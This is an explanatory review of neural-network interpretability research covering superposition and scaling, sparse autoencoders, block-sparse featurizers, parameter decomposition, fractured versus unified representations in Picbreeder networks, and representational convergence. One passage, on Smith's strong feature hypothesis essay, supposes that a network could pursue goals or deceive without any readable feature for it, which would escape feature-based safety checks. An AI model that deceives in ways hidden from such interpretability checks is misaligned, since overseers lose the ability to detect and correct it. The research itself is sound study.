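Superposition may help explain why larger language models perform better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained nearly the same autoencoder with up to 10,240 features of different frequencies and measured how the loss fell as the number of hidden values m grew. They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay left the rarer features without a direction, which they call weak superposition. Reversing the weight decay so that it pulled each direction toward length 1 produced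 strong superposition, in which every feature has a direction.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network doesn't represent. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the total frequency of the unrepresented features is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling m lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

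Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between directions. When many directions share m dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√m. The squared error grows with the square of this overlap, 1/m, so doubling m halves the loss. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions, although the loss fell even faster when α was above about 1.5. In networks of the same width, stronger superposition gave a lower loss.

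Liu and colleagues then analysed four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its weights in the model's final layer as the feature's direction. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The loss, minus a constant for the part that doesn't depend on model size, fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04).

This result is close to the prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. The wider models in these families are also deeper, so they process text better as well as storing more features. Liu and colleagues expect the two effects to be of similar size, but they have no theory of the effect of better processing. Tokens are also only the easiest features to count. The overlaps in the final layer are more direct evidence for the theory than the exponent of the loss.

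### Computing with overlapping features

In the autoencoder, the hidden layer only has to store features so that the output can recover them. Computing in superposition is harder, because each neuron applies its nonlinearity to a mixture of features. To test whether a network could do it, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input. They drew the active inputs from between −1 and 1 and gave the hidden layer of ReLU neurons separate input and output weights.

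The obvious way to compute absolute values uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. In networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, each neuron handled one feature when the features were dense. When the features were sparse enough, the networks computed approximate absolute values for more features than they had neurons.

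One method is lopsided sharing, in which a neuron serves two features with unequal weights. Suppose each output should be the absolute value of its feature, and a neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for the two features and output weights of ½ and 2. If only the second feature is active, with a value of −1, the neuron's activity is ½. It adds the correct value of 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the neuron's activity is 2. The first output gets the correct value of 1, but the second gets 4 instead of 0. Another neuron corrects this by strongly inhibiting the second output whenever the first feature is positive, which makes the total negative, and the output's ReLU turns it into zero.

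Early toy-model experiments couldn't measure how much superposition improves computation, because changing the sparsity of the features also changes the task. Recent work has used similar networks mainly to test methods of analysis. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), for instance, includes one toy model of superposition and another of compressed computation, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons. There is much less evidence about how large networks compute in superposition than about how they store features in it.

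### Single neurons

If features share neurons, the basic unit of a representation is no longer obvious. Earlier toy models suggested two alternatives to the neuron, modes in deep linear networks and groups of neurons with the same frequency in modular addition. Researchers have proposed four main candidates for trained networks in general.

The best argument for treating single neurons as the unit of representation is that the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special, unlike in deep linear networks, and training often aligns features with them. In the absolute-value networks, the neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one feature, even when other neurons in the same network responded to several. In image networks, researchers have found individual neurons that detect curves or dogs' heads.

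The main difficulty is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Even a neuron that seems to respond to only one feature may respond to others. In the absolute-value networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would see the main feature and miss the rest. Some parts of a transformer, such as the running total to which its layers add their outputs, also have no special axes, so their individual coordinates needn't mean anything.

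### Directions and sparse autoencoders

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space, and that the activity along a direction gives the strength of the feature. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". There may be more feature directions than neurons, in which case a researcher can't find them all by examining neurons one at a time.

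A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for them. It resembles the toy model turned around, since it expands a network's hidden activity x into a longer list f and then reconstructs the activity:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE's loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for having many active entries in f. Each entry, called a latent, has a direction in W_dec. If the activity is a sum of a few directions at a time, the latents should recover those directions. SAEs have found many latents that respond to a single recognisable concept, including in networks whose neurons are hard to interpret. This is the best argument for treating directions as the units of representation.

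However, the latents depend on the size of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units don't break down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two existing SAEs for the language model Gemma 2.

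To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent lowered the reconstruction error, it contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information. Latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller SAE mostly lowered the error, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents compared with the one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error kept falling, from 2.72 to 1.14, as the SAEs grew to 98,304 latents, so there was no sign of a size at which the list would be complete.

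Larger SAEs can also learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. An SAE with six latents can describe any coloured shape by activating two at a time. With nine latents, it can instead give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

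To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their SAEs. The second SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four more basic ones. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E, and others. When they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

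The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of a typical latent did not break down in this way. The experiments also covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. The results are still strong evidence against treating the latents of any one SAE as the network's true features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE size that suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

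### Subspaces and manifolds

Some features have too much internal structure for one direction to represent. The angle of a curve in an image is an example, because 359 degrees is next to 0 degrees. A network can represent angles as points on a circle in two dimensions. An SAE that may use only one latent at a time has to cover the circle with separate directions. The error can reach 38% of the circle's radius with eight evenly spaced directions, and 10% with 32. Adding more latents reduces the error further, but no single latent represents the angle.

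A manifold is a smooth shape such as a circle, a sphere or a curved sheet. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, model hidden activity as a sum of points from a few manifolds, each of which lies in its own low-dimensional subspace. Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, divides the latents into blocks. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

1. A linear map turns the hidden activity into a list of numbers, divided into blocks of equal size.
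2. The method computes the length of each block, treated as a vector, keeps the k longest blocks and sets the others to zero.
3. Another linear map reconstructs the hidden activity from the blocks that remain.

The restriction limits how many blocks are active but not the values inside them. The active blocks indicate which features are present, and the position within a block indicates which version of the feature it is. The method doesn't apply a ReLU to the values, since that would exclude part of each subspace. Rotating a block's axes changes nothing, so the unit of representation is the subspace rather than any particular direction in it.

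They first tested the method on artificial sums of known circles, spheres, tori and single directions. Three versions recovered 93–97% of the variance of each feature, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. They generated this data from the model the method assumes, so the results show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds in real networks.

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a block in the image classifier InceptionV1 that represents the angle of a curve continuously. The well-known curve-detecting neurons each respond to some of these angles. The block also contains waves of higher frequency, like the Fourier features in modular addition. One of these waves repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same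 curve upside down.

In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions, but most blocks used only two to four, so the block size alone doesn't explain the low number. But the method counts active blocks, and it can lower that count by putting two separate features that usually occur together into the same block. A two-dimensional block therefore doesn't prove that there is a two-dimensional concept. Choosing the shape remains the main difficulty for this kind of unit. They say that blocks probably won't suit every domain, and that a robot's control network, for example, may need units that follow a path through time.

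### Components of the weights

Neurons, directions and subspaces all describe a network's activity. This activity shows what the network represents at some point, but the weights determine what it does next. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are the natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because gradient descent encodes them there.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, so that only a few are needed for any one input. The simplest component is a matrix uvᵀ, which measures activity along a direction v and writes the result along a direction u. If an input has no activity along v, removing the component doesn't affect the output. A matrix can be split into more components than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

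The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to use on anything but very small networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation and made the method more stable by working with these simple matrices and removing random combinations of components during training. The new version was also better at finding the known mechanisms in toy models.

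If a component is unnecessary for an input, removing all or part of it, in any combination with other unnecessary components, should not change the output much. Random removals can miss cases where the output changes a lot, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for the removals that change it most.

This requirement should prevent the kind of splitting that occurs in SAEs. Suppose one set of weights M recognises all dogs, and a decomposition gives greyhounds and poodles a separate copy of M each. The copies add up to 2M, so a third component must be −M for the total to equal M. For a picture of a greyhound, only the greyhound copy seems necessary, but removing the third component while keeping the poodle copy makes the network apply 2M and give the wrong output. The decomposition therefore fails the test, while a single component M passes.

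Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The components were about as easy to interpret as the latents of comparable methods and showed less splitting. Some were spread over several attention heads. In one case, two components together detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used what they had learned to hand-edit the part of the model that predicts emotions, with the effect they expected. This kind of control is the strongest argument for components of the weights, since they are parts of the network itself and not of a separate model fitted to its activity.

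The main difficulty is that nobody has shown that the method works on leading language models, which are thousands of times larger than this one. The method also assumes that a network's weights divide into mechanisms that different inputs use separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

### The strong feature hypothesis

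All these methods produce lists of parts, which raises the question of whether a complete list would explain a network. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list might help with safety, because someone who had one could check which features take part in harmful behaviour. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned this in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

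The essay separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that networks represent many interesting features as directions, and Smith considers it well supported. The strong claim is that everything a network does consists of operations on such directions, each with a meaning people can understand on its own. More examples support the weak claim but provide little support for the strong one.

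The essay argues that the world has no fixed list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be a single concept or a combination of breeds, and a large enough SAE could have a separate latent for every training example. The essay also argues that some internal values may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't describe anything in the program's input or output.

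The central argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can know something tacitly, through the way it behaves, without any part of it representing that knowledge. If a chess player consults an internal statement of how knights move, something still has to apply the statement. If that always required another statement, the process would never end, so at some point the system must work in a certain way without consulting one. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search led to better positions, and no single value in the program has to contain the reason. The essay applies this argument to goals and deception, which a system might exhibit without having a feature for either.

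AlphaZero's search is ordinary code outside its neural network, so the example shows that tacit knowledge is possible but not that it is common inside networks. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this in the weights of a language model. But the argument about knights doesn't depend on the example and applies to any system that computes.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that existing methods can't distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that doesn't reduce to separate directions would count against the strong hypothesis, and cited research on multidimensional features. Another commenter asked whether a transformer's nonlinear layers were an obvious example of such a structure. The reply agreed that this is the most straightforward reading, but noted that *Toy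 Models of Superposition* had suggested these layers might work by approximately manipulating directions, with everything else acting as noise.

A third commenter suggested measuring tacit knowledge with the statistical-query theory that explains why parities are hard to learn. Smith objected that this theory measures how hard a task is, whereas two programs can solve the same task equally well, one explicitly and the other tacitly.

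Some researchers defend a weaker version of the hypothesis. According to *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, a network's activity divides, at least locally, into features in separate low-dimensional subspaces, and the network processes these features nonlinearly, alone or in small groups. This version allows features to be circles or other manifolds, and the post describes it as consistent with every toy algorithm known at the time. The weaker version doesn't require each feature to be understandable to a person, and it allows for tacit knowledge in the processing.

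In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that a better title would have said the hypothesis *is* wrong, because the endless regress rules out any version in which each feature carries its own meaning. Smith was less critical, though still sceptical, of the idea that directions are a network's main internal format, and described SAEs as useful for exploration.

Modular addition supports both the weak claim and the objection to the strong one. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on directions that represent the cosine and sine of the sum, but no direction represents the trigonometric identity used to compute them. The weights implement that identity by combining many neurons, so a complete list of the network's features would omit the rule it uses to add.

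## Networks that behave alike but represent differently

Networks that perform well on the same task can have different internal representations, as the different algorithms for modular addition show. Even two networks that give the same output for every possible input can respond very differently to a change in one weight.

### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. Plotting a hidden neuron's activity at every pixel shows what that neuron computes.

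One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked. The software then randomly changed the networks that generated those images, sometimes adding neurons or connections, to produce the next 15. Users could publish an image for others to continue from, and nobody had to aim for a particular picture. The best-known example is a skull, whose ancestors were symmetric patterns and then a face long before any of them looked like a skull.

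Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the image by gradient descent. The two networks' images look identical, but their hidden neurons behave differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons respond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most hidden neurons produce irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

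Changing one weight in small steps and redrawing the image makes the difference clearer. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem without changing the fruit. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorts the image and almost always breaks its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the evolved kind a unified factored representation. "Unified" means the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, as when the same weights produce both halves of the skull. "Factored" means independent properties have separate mechanisms, so one can change without the others. The opposite is a fractured entangled representation, in which separate mechanisms handle different cases of the same regularity, and changing one property disturbs others.

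A network can compute the absolute-value function |x| with a unified or a fractured representation. The unified network adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and multiplies the sum by a single weight, while the fractured network gives each neuron its own output weight. Both networks compute |x| when all these weights are 1. Raising the unified network's weight to 1.5 makes it output 3 at both x = −2 and x = 2, so the function stays symmetric. Raising one of the fractured network's weights to 1.5 makes it output 3 at one of those points and 2 at the other.

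### Objections

One objection is that the trained network might have an orderly representation that doesn't line up with its neurons, like the modes of a deep linear network. Kumar and colleagues looked for one with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. The patterns along these directions were only slightly more regular than those of individual neurons. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any set of axes. This answers the objection fairly well, because the evolved network still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, and the trained one still produced distortions.

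The evolved networks also use unusual nonlinearities, such as sine waves and bell curves, that make symmetric patterns easy to produce. But networks trained with only ReLU neurons had fractured representations too, as did networks trained to reproduce evolved images of a butterfly and an apple. Three images from one website are still a narrow sample.

The objection that the comparison favours Picbreeder is harder to answer. Picbreeder's users chose among images made by small changes to a network's weights, so networks whose small changes gave interesting pictures had an advantage. Changing single weights tests almost the same property. Gradient descent had only one finished image to copy, and nothing in that image indicates that mouths can open. Kumar and colleagues reply that the result is interesting because the evolved networks separated such properties without seeing many examples of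 them. The comparison shows that much better-organised networks exist, but not that gradient descent would fail to find them if the training data favoured them.

Human selection seems to matter more than the evolutionary algorithm. Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same kind of algorithm to evolve networks toward fixed Picbreeder images, and the resulting networks were much larger than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. Changing weights in one skull network from that run altered the image fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

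The evidence about large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that GPT-3 used separate mechanisms for the same sum, but the sample is tiny, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues argue that the fracture could remain even after the errors disappear, as it does in the trained skull network. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the models.

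### Follow-up tests

If a unified representation is useful, it should help a network learn something new without losing what it already knows. Lehman and Stanley tested this on the evolved networks in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They trained each network on only part of its image, first toward a variant, such as a skull with an open mouth, and then back to the original. They repeated this cycle 30 times and measured the errors in the rest of the image.

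On four such variants, the evolved networks forgot less than gradient-trained networks, even when the trained networks used the best size, nonlinearity and optimiser found in a search. When the variant was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a lot. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks did not change their images at first, but it increased forgetting on every task.

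The four variants came from changing a single weight in the evolved network, which could give that network an unfair advantage. But that weight was not among those that changed most during training. Lehman and Stanley also used an image-editing model to make new variants, including a skull with a smaller nose, and the evolved network again forgot less. Some of the variants they tried worked better than others.

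They found a similar pattern with |x| when they trained networks on positive inputs only and changed the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back. A hand-built symmetric network kept the right values for negative inputs much better than a trained one, provided the slope changed in several small steps. Trained networks forgot much less when the task was to rescale the whole function, which any network can do by scaling its output weights. The training inputs in that test also came from both sides of zero, which may have helped. A good representation therefore protects against forgetting only when the new task fits it.

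In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can produce partly factored networks in the right architecture. When they kept the evolved network's pattern of connections but retrained the other weights from random values, many hidden neurons became symmetric. They also developed a pruning method that removes one neuron when two in the same layer have very similar activity, then retrains the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons' patterns more regular.

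Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned by three other methods to the same number of weights scored zero, so the result depends on which connections remain as well as how many. The score peaked at a depth that differed between images. However, a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes this test, so the score measures robustness as much as factoring.

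Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead of the architecture. They trained a small autoencoder on the hidden activity of the main network and added its reconstruction error to the main network's loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

The constant λ sets the strength of the extra term, which favours regular patterns because they are easier to compress. The autoencoder trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best, since otherwise it could adapt to the irregular patterns.

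With this loss, gradient descent learned visibly more regular patterns for the butterfly. On division modulo 97, a transformer with weight decay generalised after about 12 times fewer training steps in the median run. Without weight decay, the speed-up was more than a hundredfold. These figures exclude the extra computation for the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's may not be necessary. But a network with regular activity may still lack a factored representation. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compact network that draws a skull might have no weight that opens the skull's mouth.

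Lehman and Stanley helped write both the original paper and the work on autoencoders, so the study by Do and colleagues is the most independent of these tests.

### Equal accuracy, unequal representation

Even within one network, features that contribute equally to the output can take up very different shares of the hidden activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to compute two features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, the hard one was the parity of four others, and the remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. The two features were statistically independent, each had its own output, and the network learned both perfectly.

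The researchers then predicted the last hidden layer's activity from each feature's value and measured how much of the activity's variance each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more, 70% against 5% in their overview diagram. If the two features move the activity in perpendicular directions, variance grows with the square of the distance, so the easy feature moves it about 3.7 (√14) times as far. The network can still read out both features equally well by giving the hard one larger output weights.

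The gap shrank but persisted when the network learned the hard feature first. Part of the reason is that a network can compute a parity in many ways, for example by first computing the parity of each of two pairs of inputs, and activity that represents an intermediate step doesn't follow the final parity. The researchers therefore also counted all the variance that depended on the four inputs in any way, which removed the gap when the hard feature was learned first. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together, so both difficulty and learning order contribute to it.

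In networks that learned two easy and two hard features, those present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference is expected because a feature present with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 10% and 0.25 for 50%. Even if both features moved the activity equally far, the rare one would explain only about a third as much variance.

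Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, where features that came earlier in the output also tended to explain more variance. However, image networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour faster. Fully connected networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons) slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training.

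A feature that explains little of the variance in a network's hidden activity can still be essential to its answers. Moving the activity along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers for that feature and left those for the easy one unchanged. A researcher who simplified the activity could miss the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. It stayed there until they kept at least four directions. The bias toward the easy feature also affects later learning. When both features predicted a new label equally reliably, classifiers trained on the hidden activity relied mainly on the easy one.

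### Evidence that models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), by contrast, argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their most striking evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same inputs as similar. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, explained this in Quanta Magazine (2026) by calling the two kinds of model "shadows of the same world". Simon and colleagues list such common representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

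Researchers can measure this agreement by giving captioned images to the two models, with the images going to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each image-caption pair, they find the ten other pairs with the most similar activity in each model, then count how many appear on both lists. If four do, the overlap for that pair is 40%. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would have an average overlap of 10/1,023, or about 1%.

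Measures that use all the distances or similarities between items are easier to misread. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can score higher without being more alike, because of their width and their depth. On centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, even unrelated representations get a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions per item. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances to find a high score by luck, while two 48-layer models give 2,304.

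To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They found the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, then rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ) and set negative results to zero. With a threshold of 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's performance:

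| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (match after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the apparent global convergence therefore came from the size of the models, while the convergence in nearest neighbours remained. The models agreed on which items were close together but not on how close they were, since a version of CKA sensitive mainly to short distances showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues call their narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is compatible with the Platonic one, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances.

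*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also links performance to similarity only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap, and adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging toward. CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates these two differences by comparing relations and distances at both local and global scales. Researchers also disagree about which inputs to use, because nobody can compare two models on every possible sentence or image.

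### Why both findings can be true

Suppose two models place six items on a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 5 | 6 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 100%. But the distance from dog to car is 4 in model A and 19 in model B. A researcher could therefore report perfect convergence or a clear difference, depending on whether they compared neighbours or distances.

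Similarity measures also give more weight to the features that account for most of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features, using a method based on the distances between inputs. Two networks that both computed hard parities looked less alike than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Models can therefore appear to converge because they share strong, simple features, even if they differ on weaker ones that also affect their answers. Networks can also look different when they compute the same hard feature, because they can reach it through different intermediate steps. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (2025), notes that the similarity in such comparisons is partly real, because the networks do share the easy computations. Analysing representations is still useful, but it may miss features that the researcher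 doesn't already know to look for.

None of these measures tests for fracture in the sense of Kumar and colleagues, because they compare activity, not the effects of changing weights. The two networks that compute |x| have identical activity in their ReLU neurons and identical outputs, so any of these measures would give a perfect score when applied to those neurons or outputs. Yet changing one weight breaks the symmetry in only one of the networks.

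The word "factored" can also describe a network's activity alone. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how a network can represent independent parts of the world in separate, perpendicular subspaces. For five parts with three possible states each, a joint representation needs 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, while separate subspaces need only 5 × 2 = 10. Even if a transformer's activity is factored in this way, several redundant mechanisms in its weights could produce the activity in each subspace.

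The experiments also differ in their data, since the models that converge learned from large, varied collections and each skull network learned a single image. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually represents symmetry only once. Measuring neighbour overlap and the effects of changing weights in such networks would show whether models that become more alike also become less fractured.
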